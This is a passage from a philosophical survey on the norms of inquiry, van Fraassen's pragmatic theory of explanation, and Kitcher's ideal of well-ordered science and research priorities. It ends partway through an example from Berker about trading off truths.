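Friedman leans towards giving up the traditional permission, so that people would often, but not always, be allowed to believe what their evidence supports. Suppose a man should be working out his share of a restaurant bill, but eavesdrops on the next table and learns that someone there had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. On the revised view, he has acquired knowledge that he was not epistemically permitted to acquire. Most epistemologists think that a person is justified in believing whatever he knows, and that if his belief is justified, he was permitted to form it. Friedman acknowledges that she would have to reject at least one of these claims.

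The restaurant case also suggests that she has misidentified the man's mistake, which is listening to the remark rather than believing it. Once he has heard it, believing it takes no further effort, and refusing to believe it wouldn't help him with the bill. Her argument is stronger for beliefs that take some thought, such as the one about the time in Shanghai, because forming such a belief is itself a distraction.

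### Are the norms of inquiry practical?

Many of Friedman's critics accept that she ought to keep counting but deny that this "ought" is epistemic. Falbo compares her with someone who goes to the grocery store because he wants to cook a gourmet dinner. His aim is gastronomic, but nobody concludes that special gastronomic norms govern his trip. He is taking the means to an end. Falbo thinks an inquirer is doing the same, and that the aim of an activity doesn't determine what kind of norm governs it. She also borrows an example from Sophie Horowitz. People inquire better when they aren't hungry, so if every norm that helps inquiry is epistemic, epistemic norms will sometimes require them to eat a sandwich.

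Kelp's view provides a reply. A person can go to the grocery store without a gastronomic aim, perhaps to buy detergent, but nobody can inquire without an epistemic aim. Inquiry might therefore have its own norms, as chess does. The rules of chess don't require a player to eat. Falbo answers that baseball and Pokémon also have built-in aims, and that recognising a separate kind of normativity for each would be extravagant. She also doubts that inquiry has fixed rules as an invented game does.

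In *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, Flamini objects to the instrumental principle itself. Wanting to know how to kill his business partner and hide her body doesn't give a man a duty to find out. Friedman anticipated this kind of worry and says that the inquirers in her examples have excellent reasons for wanting their answers. But then the duty seems to come from those reasons and not from the want. Flamini allows that a reason to inquire can be epistemic, practical or both, but he argues that any *duty* to inquire is practical. If he is right, Friedman has a practical duty to count and an epistemic permission to think about polar bears, and these don't conflict, just as a duty to catch a train doesn't conflict with permission to stay in the station café.

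In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, Domínguez argues that Friedman's work presents philosophers with a dilemma. They can accept the zetetic turn and revise their norms of belief, or they can keep those norms and explain what is wrong with the reasons for the turn. He takes the second option, partly because of a pair of cases. Erika, out for a walk, wonders whether the local cinema is showing her favourite film this evening. She checks a reliable website and learns that it starts at eight. Eric, an estate agent, looks up the same film on the same website, but he has only five minutes to check a property before two buyers arrive, and looking up the film leaves him no time to check the bathroom. On Friedman's view, Eric's belief about the film would be epistemically impermissible and Erika's would be permissible. Yet they have the same evidence and used it in the same way, and the only difference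 seems to be that Eric should have been working.

This is a good case against Friedman because it keeps fixed everything that bears on the truth of the belief. She could reply that Eric's failure to find out about the bathroom is an epistemic failure, since it is a failure to gain knowledge. But that would criticize how he used his five minutes and still wouldn't count against his belief that the film starts at eight.

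### Judging the search and the belief separately

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad distinguishes norms of inquiry from norms of belief without first deciding whether the norms of inquiry are practical. In one example, a detective called Holmes is interviewing a murder witness when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. If Holmes watches the bird, he inquires badly, because he will miss what the witness says. But what he comes to believe about the bird may still be rational. Thorstad sees no contradiction, because the first judgment is about what Holmes does and the second is about the belief he forms.

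People can likewise make the right practical decision in a bad way. Thorstad imagines Mudge, who sees a child drowning and flips a coin to decide whether to save it. The coin lands heads, so she saves the child. She intended to do the right thing, but she chose it in a terrible way. Thorstad also points out that leading evidentialists never meant to tell people how to inquire. Richard Feldman, for example, said that evidentialism concerns what it is rational to believe at a given moment, not how to conduct inquiry over time. So Friedman's argument can succeed against a norm about *forming* beliefs without refuting a norm about *having* them.

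Friedman anticipated this move, and thinks it would be odd if people were permitted to have beliefs they weren't permitted to acquire. It is a little odd, but it happens in familiar cases. A student who cheats by reading an answer over someone's shoulder shouldn't have looked, but now that he has seen the answer, he would be silly not to believe it.

Falbo raises a harder problem for Thorstad with the example of Enzo, a scientist whose colleagues dislike him and who has overwhelming evidence of this. Enzo can work only if he thinks he is popular, so through wishful thinking he comes to believe that he is the friendliest person in the lab. Because the belief helps his research, a zetetic norm might apply to it and count it as rational. If that norm were also epistemic, the belief would be both epistemically rational and epistemically irrational. Falbo avoids this contradiction by treating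 the zetetic norm as practical.

She uses Enzo mainly against the zetetic turn, together with Giada, who looks up from her book and sees a bird fly past. Giada's belief about the bird is rational, although she wasn't asking about birds and will never need to know. If epistemic norms existed only to help people inquire, Enzo's belief would seem to be in order, and it would be hard to say what was good about Giada's. Friedman can partly answer the objection about Enzo. She denies that people may always believe what their evidence supports, but that doesn't commit her to saying they may believe what it contradicts. She also leaves room for a general ban on believing without good evidence, though she would have to explain how that ban serves Enzo's inquiries, which are going better because he breaks it.

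### Inquirers with limited time

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad argues that a good theory of inquiry has to judge inquirers by what they can do with the time, memory and attention they have, and by what they give up in using them. In an example from his earlier paper, a lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and goes straight for the nearest. If she had studied the scene for longer, she would have noticed that another swimmer was in more danger. Her decision was still sensible, because studying everyone would have taken too much time.

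The same holds for counting windows. If Friedman needs only a rough price for cleaning them, she could start from the number in a similar building and adjust it for height. She wouldn't then know how many windows there are, but she might have inquired as well as anyone could in ten minutes. Thorstad thinks it is hard to explain why such shortcuts are rational if inquiry aims at knowledge. Beddor's view does better, since the rough figure improves Friedman's credences by ruling out numbers far too high or too low. But the value of her credences doesn't determine whether the improvement from a full count is worth another fifty minutes.

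In the book, Thorstad also argues that no distinctively epistemic norms govern inquiry. He thinks inquiry is governed by what the person should do all things considered, and knowledge is one of the things to consider. In a symposium on the book in Syndicate, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting his time, but he can still investigate it well or badly, depending on whether he uses reliable sources and weighs the evidence against it. Thorstad replies that his theory could allow for such standards, though he doesn't accept them himself. Even if an inquiry can be good or bad *as* an inquiry, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to inquire in that way, just as nobody ought to commit a burglary because it would be good as a burglary. Peláez's standards seem to matter to the investigator only once he has a reason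 to want a true answer.

Another contributor, Z Quanbeck, thinks Thorstad's standard is too demanding for one of Thorstad's own aims, which is to show that much apparently biased thinking is rational for people with limited powers. Thorstad judges inquiries by how much good they do, and ordinary people who take shortcuts may often fail that test too.

### Someone who doesn't want to know

Friedman's instrumental principle applies to someone only if she wants to answer a question. Thorstad similarly says that the principle gets its force partly from the value of truth and partly from the inquirer's desire to figure something out. So a being that had beliefs but never wanted to answer a question could not break the principle, even if it did nothing to find anything out. It could still break epistemic norms by believing things its evidence didn't support.

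Falbo quotes a passage in which Thomas Kelly imagines someone whose beliefs always fit her evidence but who constantly fails to do what she must to achieve her cognitive goals. She is perfectly rational in her beliefs but hopeless at pursuing her goals. If she had no cognitive goals, the criticism would no longer apply, because there would be nothing she was failing to find out in the sense that matters to the instrumental principle. Her beliefs would still be rational, but all of them would be like Giada's belief about the bird.

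Such a being is puzzling for a strict defender of the zetetic turn. If the norms of belief get their authority from people's inquiries, they seem to have none over a being that has no inquiries. Yet if it saw a bird and believed it had seen an elephant, something would have gone wrong with its belief. This is a good reason to think that at least some epistemic norms don't depend on wanting answers.

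It is less clear that zetetic norms always depend on wanting an answer. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, whose view Falbo discusses, thinks that wanting an answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason to look for it. A man may long to know how many blades of grass are on his lawn and have no reason to count them, while someone who doesn't care when the staff meeting is may have a reason to find out, because he has a reason to do his job well. If so, a being that wanted no answers might still have reasons to inquire, but they would have to come from something else that it had reason to do or achieve. On a theory of this kind, reasons to inquire still depend on goals, but not on wanting an answer. A doctor who has lost all curiosity about her patients should still order the blood test, because they need treatment and it is her job to provide it.

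## Do good explanations depend on the asker's interests?

The doctor's job gives her a reason to find out whether her patient has an infection, but it doesn't affect whether he has one. But whether an answer to "Why is he ill?" is a good one seems to depend on who is asking. An answer that satisfies the patient could be useless to a hospital inspector or an immunologist. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that philosophers went wrong by leaving out the context. He thinks context matters because an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and people can use the same words to ask different questions on different occasions.

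### What the priest asked Willie Sutton

In a probably apocryphal story, a priest asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed them instead of, say, corner shops.

The two questions have the same *topic*, which is that Sutton robs banks. They differ in their *contrast class*, the set of alternatives in view, which includes the topic itself:

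- the priest's question: {Sutton robs banks, Sutton earns an honest living}
- Sutton's question: {Sutton robs banks, Sutton robs corner shops, Sutton robs private houses}

"That's where the money is" explains why the robber chooses banks over the other targets in the second set. It does little to explain why he robs at all, the contrast in the first set, since most people know where the money is and don't steal it.

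The third part of a why-question is its *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing could count as a reason. Suppose someone asks why an electrical conductor in a power station is warped rather than straight. She may want to know what events led to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. If she already knows that, she may be asking about standing conditions, such as a strong magnetic field. Or she may think, perhaps wrongly, that the warp has a function, and want to know what that function is.

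Van Fraassen holds that a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, and A is true. The word "because" adds only the claim that A is the sort of reason requested.

A why-question *arises* in a context if the accepted theories and facts imply that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and don't rule out a true answer of the right sort. Cani's *The Pragmatics of explanation* (2016) illustrates this with paresis, a disease that affects a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis. Someone can ask why John got paresis when his brothers didn't, and the answer is that only he had syphilis. But if medicine implies that nothing distinguishes John from the other untreated patients, the question of why he got paresis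 and they didn't does not arise.

Van Fraassen also says how to judge answers, though less confidently. A good answer should be probable, and it should favour the topic over its alternatives, which it can do even while making the topic less likely. Suppose, to illustrate his figures, that a race has a thousand runners. Ada and nine other favourites each have a 9.9 per cent chance of winning, and the remaining 990 runners share 1 per cent. The organisers then move the race to a mountain. Ada's chance falls to 9 per cent, but every other runner's is now below 0.1 per cent. If she wins, the move helps to explain why she won rather than one of the others.

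### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen uses the relevance relation to deal with an old problem for Carl Hempel, who held that scientists explain a fact by deriving it from laws and other facts. If a tower has height *h* and the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

*l* = *h* / tan α.

With the sun at 30 degrees, a tower 175 feet high casts a shadow of about 303 feet. Using the law that light travels in straight lines, someone can derive the shadow's length from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow, but the second derivation doesn't seem to explain why the tower is that tall. Sylvain Bromberger drew attention to cases of this kind, such as the flagpole and its shadow, in the early 1960s. Hempel's account doesn't distinguish the two derivations. Many philosophers think the difference lies in nature, because the tower causes the shadow and not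 the other way round. Van Fraassen thinks it depends on the context, and tells a story in which the shadow's length explains the tower's height.

The narrator is having tea with an elderly chevalier on a terrace when the shadow of a tower reaches them, and the narrator asks why the shadow has to be so long. The chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The height, together with the sun's position and the laws of optics, explains the shadow. That night a housemaid gives a different account. She says the tower stands where the chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the height.

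The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* makes the obvious objection that the chevalier's *desire* for a shadow explains the tower's height, not the shadow itself. If he had got his trigonometry wrong and the shadow had always stopped short of the terrace, his vow would still explain why the tower was 175 feet high. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, adds that the story doesn't solve Hempel's problem. Someone who knows about the vow can use the shadow's length as a clue to what the builder intended, but that doesn't show why the shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics fail to explain the height by themselves.

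Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem instead of solving it in its original form. The story shows that people can ask about a tower's purpose as well as its effects, but not that an effect can explain its cause whenever someone takes an interest in it.

### Kennedy and the stars

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, made a more general objection, which is that the theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out their example, which runs roughly as follows:

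1. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963.
2. The contrast class contains this statement and similar ones for the other days of 1963.
3. The relevance relation is astral influence, so the question asks for a reason in the stars.
4. An astrologer gives a true description of the positions of the stars and planets, and his theory predicts from it that Kennedy would die on 22 November.
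5. The description is the sort of reason the question asks for, so it is a direct answer.
6. Since an explanation is an answer to a why-question, the stars explain why Kennedy died that day.

Nobody can reject the description for conflicting with known facts, because the stars and planets really were in those positions.

Kitcher gives a version that does not rely on astrology. It works with any two truths, such as that Neptune has moons and that Sutton robbed banks. The question is why Sutton robbed banks rather than not, and the relevance relation consists of a single pairing, which links Neptune's moons to that topic and contrast. This relation is legitimate because logicians allow a relation to be a bare list of what goes with what. The only direct answer is then "because Neptune has moons", and the same method lets any truth explain any other.

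Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a restriction van Fraassen states elsewhere in the book: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science provides a list of factors, and the asker's interests determine which of them are relevant. After a fatal car crash, for instance, a doctor may cite a haemorrhage, a police officer the driver's negligence and a mechanic a fault in the car, all of which are on the list. Astral influence is not on the list, so a scientist should refuse to answer the question about Kennedy.

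This deals with the astrologer, but not quite as Cani suggests. He says the question can't arise because our background knowledge contains no astrology. But on van Fraassen's definition, a question fails to arise only if the background implies that it has no true answer of the right sort, and a science that merely didn't mention astral influence would not imply this. Lloyd and Anderson notice this gap and allow that a question may arise even if a scientist shouldn't answer it. The restriction to scientifically relevant factors therefore has to exclude the astrologer's answer, and that restriction isn't part of van Fraassen's formal definition of a why-question.

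According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the restriction also reduces the theory to the claim that a scientific explanation uses accepted science and a kind of relevance that scientists accept. That claim gives no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. An admirer of van Fraassen may reply that no one has produced a better general test.

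Scientists can also accept the wrong things. Lloyd and Anderson say that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. They add that people can tell which relations are objective only by consulting their theories. That may be true, but a sixteenth-century physician who blamed a plague on the planets was wrong about why his patients died, even though his theories made the explanation reasonable to accept. Lloyd and Anderson would see this as a disagreement about objectivity that a theory of explanation can't settle, since they think both sides can describe equally well how scientists explain things.

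### Which question, and which answer?

The reply to Kitcher and Salmon is that accepted science, not the asker's interests, rules out the stars as an explanation of Kennedy's death. Even someone who cared only about astrology would not get an astrological explanation. We should therefore distinguish the claim that an asker's interests select which question she is asking from the claim that, once the question is fixed, her interests also determine whether an answer is correct.

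The first claim is hard to deny, and it is compatible with the view that causes exist independently of what anyone wants to know. Khalifa points out that van Fraassen and Peter Lipton both advocate contrastive explanation, although they disagree about whether a theory's explanatory power is a reason to believe it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India that a peasant blames on the drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store enough food. They needn't disagree, because the peasant may be asking why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the official why there is one in India and not in other countries.

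Lipton proposes that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause that made the difference. Smith's syphilis explains why he got paresis and Jones didn't, but only if Jones didn't have syphilis. The asker's interests determine whom she compares with Smith, but not whether Jones had syphilis or whether syphilis causes paresis. A realist about causes can therefore accept that explanations depend on interests in this way, while denying that causal facts do.

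Lipton admits that he has no general rule for choosing how to describe a cause, and the asker's interests might fill this gap in his model. Suppose a philosopher is invited to both Monash and Oxford and goes to Monash. The cause was present in both cases and made no difference if it is described as "an invitation", but it was present in only one if it is described as "an invitation to Monash". Lipton wants the first description, since the Monash invitation clearly doesn't explain why the philosopher chose Monash over Oxford. If only the asker's interests could determine the right description, the second claim would be partly true. The example suggests otherwise, because the invitation fails to explain the choice of Monash whoever is asking.

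Peter Achinstein gives a stronger argument for the second claim. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained how atoms scatter alpha particles by proposing that their positive charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Achinstein thinks this was a better explanation than a formula for the scattering alone, because physicists at the time wanted an explanation at the subatomic level. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he also distinguishes a good explanation from a correct one, which only has to give a true answer. So the physicists' interests may have made Rutherford's explanation good for them without affecting whether it was correct.

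One of Van Fraassen's own examples also counts against the second claim. A university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, and it rejects Janet, so her sex seems to help explain her rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. A campaigner may care more about sex than about departments, but that doesn't make "because she is a woman" the better answer. Van Fraassen says that context selects which background knowledge to use in judging an answer, though he admits he can't say much about how. Still, it would be a mistake to ignore the departmental figures because they are inconvenient.

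### What the answerer needs to know

To answer a why-question helpfully, a person needs to know what contrast the asker has in mind, what sort of reason she wants and what she already knows, but askers usually state none of these. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the contrast. They divided 200 participants into four groups and gave every group the same 15 short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The first group judged which alternative someone had in mind when asking "Why did Sally open the window?", such as Sally turning on the air conditioning or someone else opening the window. The other three groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

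Judgements of what could have happened instead were the best predictor of the contrasts that people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three kinds of judgement overlapped a good deal, so the experiment can't fully separate them. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the asker knew what they knew, which real answerers often can't assume. They gave the same tasks to four language models and found a weaker and less consistent link between the models' expectations and the contrasts they chose. Even so, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the same most common choice as the human participants in 12 of the 15 scenarios.

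The answerer doesn't have to share the asker's interest. An economist with no stake in the famine can tell the peasant about the drought and the official about the grain stores, if she knows which comparison each is making. Sharing an interest may help someone recognise it. Someone who has lost a child may see at once that a grieving mother who asks "Why did he die?" isn't asking about the mechanics of the crash, but a tactful police officer can learn the same thing about her question from experience.

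A person can also know what someone wants to know and be unwilling to tell them. Sutton could have fully understood the priest's question, without caring about his own soul, and still chosen to answer a different one.

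## Who decides which truths are worth seeking?

An asker's interests help to determine which question she is asking. Science has many askers with different interests. Governments, companies and charities pay for research, scientists carry it out, and people who do neither have to live with the results. Agreeing to seek the truth would not spare them an argument about interests. That instruction is about as useful as Popper's "Observe!", because there is no end of truths. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, mentions the infinitely many truths about what his office contains and how the contents have been arranged over time. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines setting out to establish how many times the letter "e" occurs in a university library. Even if his methods were excellent and his answer true, hardly anyone would want to pay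 for it.

### Ranking truths

Magnus considers whether anyone could rank truths without mentioning what people care about. One proposal is that a truth matters if it helps people discover more truths. The number of "e"s in the library would help someone work out the average per book, but that doesn't make the number important unless the average matters, which would itself need explaining. Another proposal is to prefer whichever project yields more truths. But most projects could yield infinitely many, so counting truths doesn't help to rank the projects. We can safely say that one body of truths is better to know than another if it contains all of the other and more. But this rarely helps with a real choice, since neither a study of malaria nor a study of black holes contains the other.

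In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher, one of van Fraassen's critics, argues that no such ranking exists. As Brown explains, Kitcher compares science to map-making. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out the hills, while a topographic map shows the hills but won't help a passenger change trains. Kitcher thinks a complete scientific account of the world is as impossible as an atlas that serves every purpose. A description of the chemistry behind every birth would not help someone who wants to know why the numbers of boys and girls born follow a certain trend, but an account of how natural selection acts on the ratio might. Kitcher also considers the suggestion that science aims to find the laws of nature or the fundamental causal processes, and asks why having them would be so valuable.

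He concludes that significance depends on people's practical interests and curiosity. He remains a realist about truth, so he holds that interests affect which questions are worth asking but not which answers are correct.

### A significance graph

Most scientific questions matter only because other questions do. Kitcher represents this with a *significance graph*, in which arrows lead from one item to another that inherits significance from it. The items can be questions, claims, techniques, pieces of equipment or parts of the natural world. Magnus gives a small example from medicine before the discovery of the syphilis bacterium in 1905. As an outline, it looks roughly like this:

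- How can people stay healthy?
  - What causes syphilis?
    - How do cases vary with climate and season?
  - How can doctors treat syphilis?
    - How do cases vary with climate and season?

The last question appears twice because it was significant for two reasons. Physicians hoped that the pattern of cases would be a clue both to the cause of the disease and to a treatment. After the discovery of the bacterium, they no longer needed the clue, so the question lost its significance, although it still had a true answer and the old records were as accurate as before. Questions about the bacterium took its place.

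The outline resembles the detective's tree of questions in the necklace case, but its links depend on what scientists currently think would help rather than on logical entailment. Like her tree, it takes the top question for granted. People ask the top question in this example for a practical reason, but other graphs start from something people simply want to know, such as what dinosaurs were like. Magnus mentions a child in a museum looking up at the jaws of a *Tyrannosaurus* without wondering what use the fossil might have.

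Brown calls natural curiosity "a weak peg on which to hang the significance of science". Anyone can ask about dinosaurs what Kitcher asked about the laws of nature, and Kitcher can reply only that most people see the point of such questions and regard those who don't as lacking something. Brown prefers to follow Dewey and look for significance in problems that arise within a practice, as when two astronomical measurements disagree. This better explains why specialists work on questions that no child would wonder about. But it doesn't settle whether people outside astronomy should pay for another telescope. Kitcher's graphs don't settle this either, because their arrows show that a question matters but not how much.

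### Well-ordered science

In *Organizing Inquiry* and the chapter that follows it, Kitcher tries to say how a society should divide its resources among projects. He doubts that anyone can work out what is good for people independently of what they would want on reflection, so he starts from their preferences. He rejects a simple majority vote, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because most voters know little about what research could achieve and would tend to favour quick benefits and a few fashionable topics. His model is a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. They explain what they would like and how much, learn more about the options, and settle on a plan that nobody finds too unattractive.

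Kitcher imagines representatives of all the points of view in a society doing something similar for science:

1. Each representative starts with her own preferences. She then learns what the possible lines of research could lead to, including what they would contribute to pure knowledge, and revises her preferences accordingly. Kitcher calls the result "tutored" preferences.
2. The representatives explain their preferences to one another. Each respects the others' wishes and looks for a list of desired outcomes, with weights, that leaves nobody badly underrepresented. If they can't agree on one, they vote.
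3. Experts with no personal stake estimate how likely each project is to produce the outcomes on the list. If the experts disagree, the representatives receive a record of the disagreement.
4. For each possible budget, a disinterested arbitrator finds the set of projects with the highest expected value, leaving out any that would violate the moral limits the representatives have set.
5. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, by majority vote if necessary.

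The fourth step can favour a project that the representatives value less. Suppose they value a tuberculosis vaccine at 100 and a survey of nearby galaxies at 10. The experts give one vaccine project a 5 per cent chance of success and the survey a 90 per cent chance. The vaccine project then has an expected value of 5 and the survey 9, so the arbitrator picks the survey if the two cost the same.

The arbitrator is much like the parking clerk. He needs no wishes of his own, and the experts are supposed to have none that bear on the case, but the ranking still depends on what the representatives want. Science is *well-ordered* if it pursues the projects this process would select, by methods the representatives would allow, and if people then apply the results as the representatives would recommend.

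Kitcher offers this process as a standard, which any institutions that lead to the same research would meet. He doesn't want anyone to hold the meetings, and says that imitating them across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because discussions among real people are costly and go wrong. Helen Longino, in her review *Science and the Common Good* (2002), describes Kitcher's standard as public control of the agenda and applications of science, though not of its methods. In *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), Kitcher stresses that he has described an ideal and not a way of governing science. Working out how to govern it would require a great deal of empirical knowledge that he says he lacks.

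### Why obey an imaginary vote?

Kitcher justifies his standard partly by saying he is writing for societies that already accept democratic ideals. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, replies that people can value democracy without thinking it should settle everything. He argues that none of the usual reasons for having democracy supports Kitcher's standard.

Some of those reasons concern the effects of voting. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves people's characters, but people don't get this benefit when an imaginary representative votes for them. Others say that large groups of voters tend to find the best policy. An imaginary electorate might be better at this, but we would have to guess what it chose. Keren adds that if imaginary votes were as useful as real ones, we could do without elections.

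The remaining reasons concern equality. Keren argues that if people have equal rights, including rights to property, they may spend their own money on research that a majority would not have chosen. He also considers questions whose answers would have no foreseeable use. The choice among these most affects the scientists who devote their lives to them, so a utilitarian might give those scientists a larger say.

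The argument from property is stronger for a rich amateur with a telescope than for a ministry spending taxes. Keren thinks his conclusion holds for public money too, because a democratic society could vote for principles of distribution that don't require its research to match an imaginary vote. This shows the standard doesn't follow from a belief in equality, though it could still be reasonable. Keren leaves the standard a smaller role. He thinks that if we find ideal representatives would reject our priorities, we should check whether we have ignored someone's interests.

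Longino asked how privately funded research could come under Kitcher's ideal. Kitcher found the question "somewhat peculiar". He thinks anyone who accepts the ideal should resist the privatisation of research, because markets respond to the untutored preferences of the rich. This does not answer someone like Keren, who thinks people have a right to fund the research they like.

### Neglected diseases

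Kitcher's main example of badly ordered science is the "10/90 gap", an estimate from the 1990s that only 10 per cent of the money for health research goes to the diseases that cause 90 per cent of the world's burden of disease. Per unit of burden, all other diseases therefore receive 81 times as much funding. Kitcher complained in 2002 that researchers were putting more into reducing obesity and stopping hair loss than into a vaccine for tuberculosis.

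In later work, he says that his ideal representatives would adopt a "fair-share principle". Under this principle, each disease should receive research in proportion to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases, setting aside how hard each is to tackle. The neglected diseases would then receive 90 per cent of the money instead of 10.

Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, doubts that anyone could know what Kitcher's representatives would choose. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, but one is much harder to treat. The fair-share principle gives them equal funding if difficulty is ignored. Once difficulty is considered, representatives who wanted the most benefit for the money would favour the easier one. If they thought that patients with either disease had an equal claim to a cure, they might spend more on the harder one. They might also favour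 whichever disease affects people who are already worse off. Kitcher's description of the representatives doesn't determine which of these they would choose.

The difficulty is greater when choosing between medicine, education and cosmology, which can't be compared by a common measure such as suffering. Larroulet Philippi contrasts Kitcher's procedure with John Rawls's, in which imaginary representatives choose principles of justice from a short list without knowing who they are. Philosophers still disagree about what Rawls's representatives would pick. Kitcher's have to produce a complete list of projects, and by 2011 he wanted them to speak for everyone in the world, including people not yet born. A trial with a citizens' panel wouldn't settle the matter, since real citizens don't understand every line of research or devote themselves to one another's wishes.

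Kitcher argues that without an ideal, attempts to improve research are "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would look like. For example, Keren points out that any plausible view of equality would condemn the 10/90 gap. We therefore don't need to consult Kitcher's imaginary representatives to see that the gap is wrong, and on finer questions we can't tell what they would say. Kitcher's own example shows the danger of guessing. He puts research on obesity in the same class as research on hair loss, but well-informed representatives might not have, because obesity contributes to a great deal of illness in poor countries as well as rich ones.

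### Leaving scientists to choose

Magnus thinks the representatives' verdict doesn't exist for research without foreseeable uses. A representative who learns about a banana disease will probably see that it is a problem, however she hears about it. Whether she becomes curious about neutrinos may depend on who explains them and whether she is hungry. Kitcher's description leaves such details out, so it can't determine how much the representatives would spend on particle physics or space exploration. They also wouldn't have picked out Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, whose importance biologists recognised only after his death. They could set aside some money for speculative projects, but they still wouldn't know which ones to fund. Magnus suggests that Kitcher might limit his ideal to practical research and leave basic research free.

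Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended scientists' freedom to choose their own problems in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If a manager gave each helper a separate pile of pieces, few of the pieces in any pile would fit together. The helpers do better if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one of them places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. In the same way, Polanyi thinks, scientists who choose their own problems and adjust to one another's results achieve a coordination that no central authority could plan. No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge work in fields close to her own, and because these areas of competence overlap, standards stay similar throughout science.

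Kitcher agrees that this can happen without anyone trying to help the community. He imagines chemists who all want the prize for working out the structure of an important molecule. Suppose ten chemists use a safe method with a 60 per cent chance of success, so that each has a 6 per cent chance of the prize. A riskier method has only a 20 per cent chance of success but is faster if it works. A chemist who switches to it raises her own chance of the prize to 20 per cent and, if the two methods succeed or fail independently, raises the community's chance of an answer from 60 to 68 per cent. Kitcher warns that the same desire for fame can lead researchers to jump to conclusions that suit popular prejudices.

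Polanyi also argued that nobody can steer basic science towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. When he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio in January 1945 about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded that July. The story is a good reason not to demand a list of uses from every physicist, but it doesn't justify ignoring foreseeable uses, such as those of a tuberculosis vaccine.

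The jigsaw analogy also makes choosing problems look easier than it is. A jigsaw has one finished picture, and every piece belongs in it. If Kitcher is right that no ideal atlas exists, scientists have no such picture to complete. They may coordinate very well on one set of problems while nobody works on questions that matter a great deal to people outside science.

### When a tool changes the agenda

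Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a shift of this kind in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise natural-science papers whose authors had used AI, from early machine learning to recent generative models. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against human experts' labels, on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. They then applied it to 41.3 million papers.

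Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers plotted papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and compared how widely the points spread. By this measure, papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range. The papers that built on them also engaged with one another 22 per cent less. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards areas that already have plenty of data.

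The study compares scientists who chose to use AI with others who didn't, so ambition or good funding may explain part of the difference in their careers. The narrowing is also small, and most of the papers date from before the latest AI systems. A narrower range of topics isn't always worse, since science would lose little if everyone stopped pursuing trivial questions, such as counting "e"s. The study measures how far apart topics are, but not how much they matter to anyone.

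Even so, it describes a plausible way for an agenda to change without anyone deciding that it should. Kitcher's chemist gains by leaving the crowded method, but a scientist with a tool that needs a lot of data may gain by working where many others do. If many scientists make that move, diseases with poor records could fall further behind, although the study did not test this. Each scientist who moves may well discover more than she would have by staying, but the question she left remains unanswered.

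## May an inquirer give up some truths to gain others?

A scientist who leaves one question to work on another gives up some truths for the sake of others, and hardly anyone would call her irrational for it. Giving up a belief that her evidence supports looks much worse. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, describes a scientist who has concluded, after long thought, that God does not exist. She needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is such a bad liar that she can win it only by actually coming to believe in God. With the money, she would learn many important truths and correct many of her mistakes.

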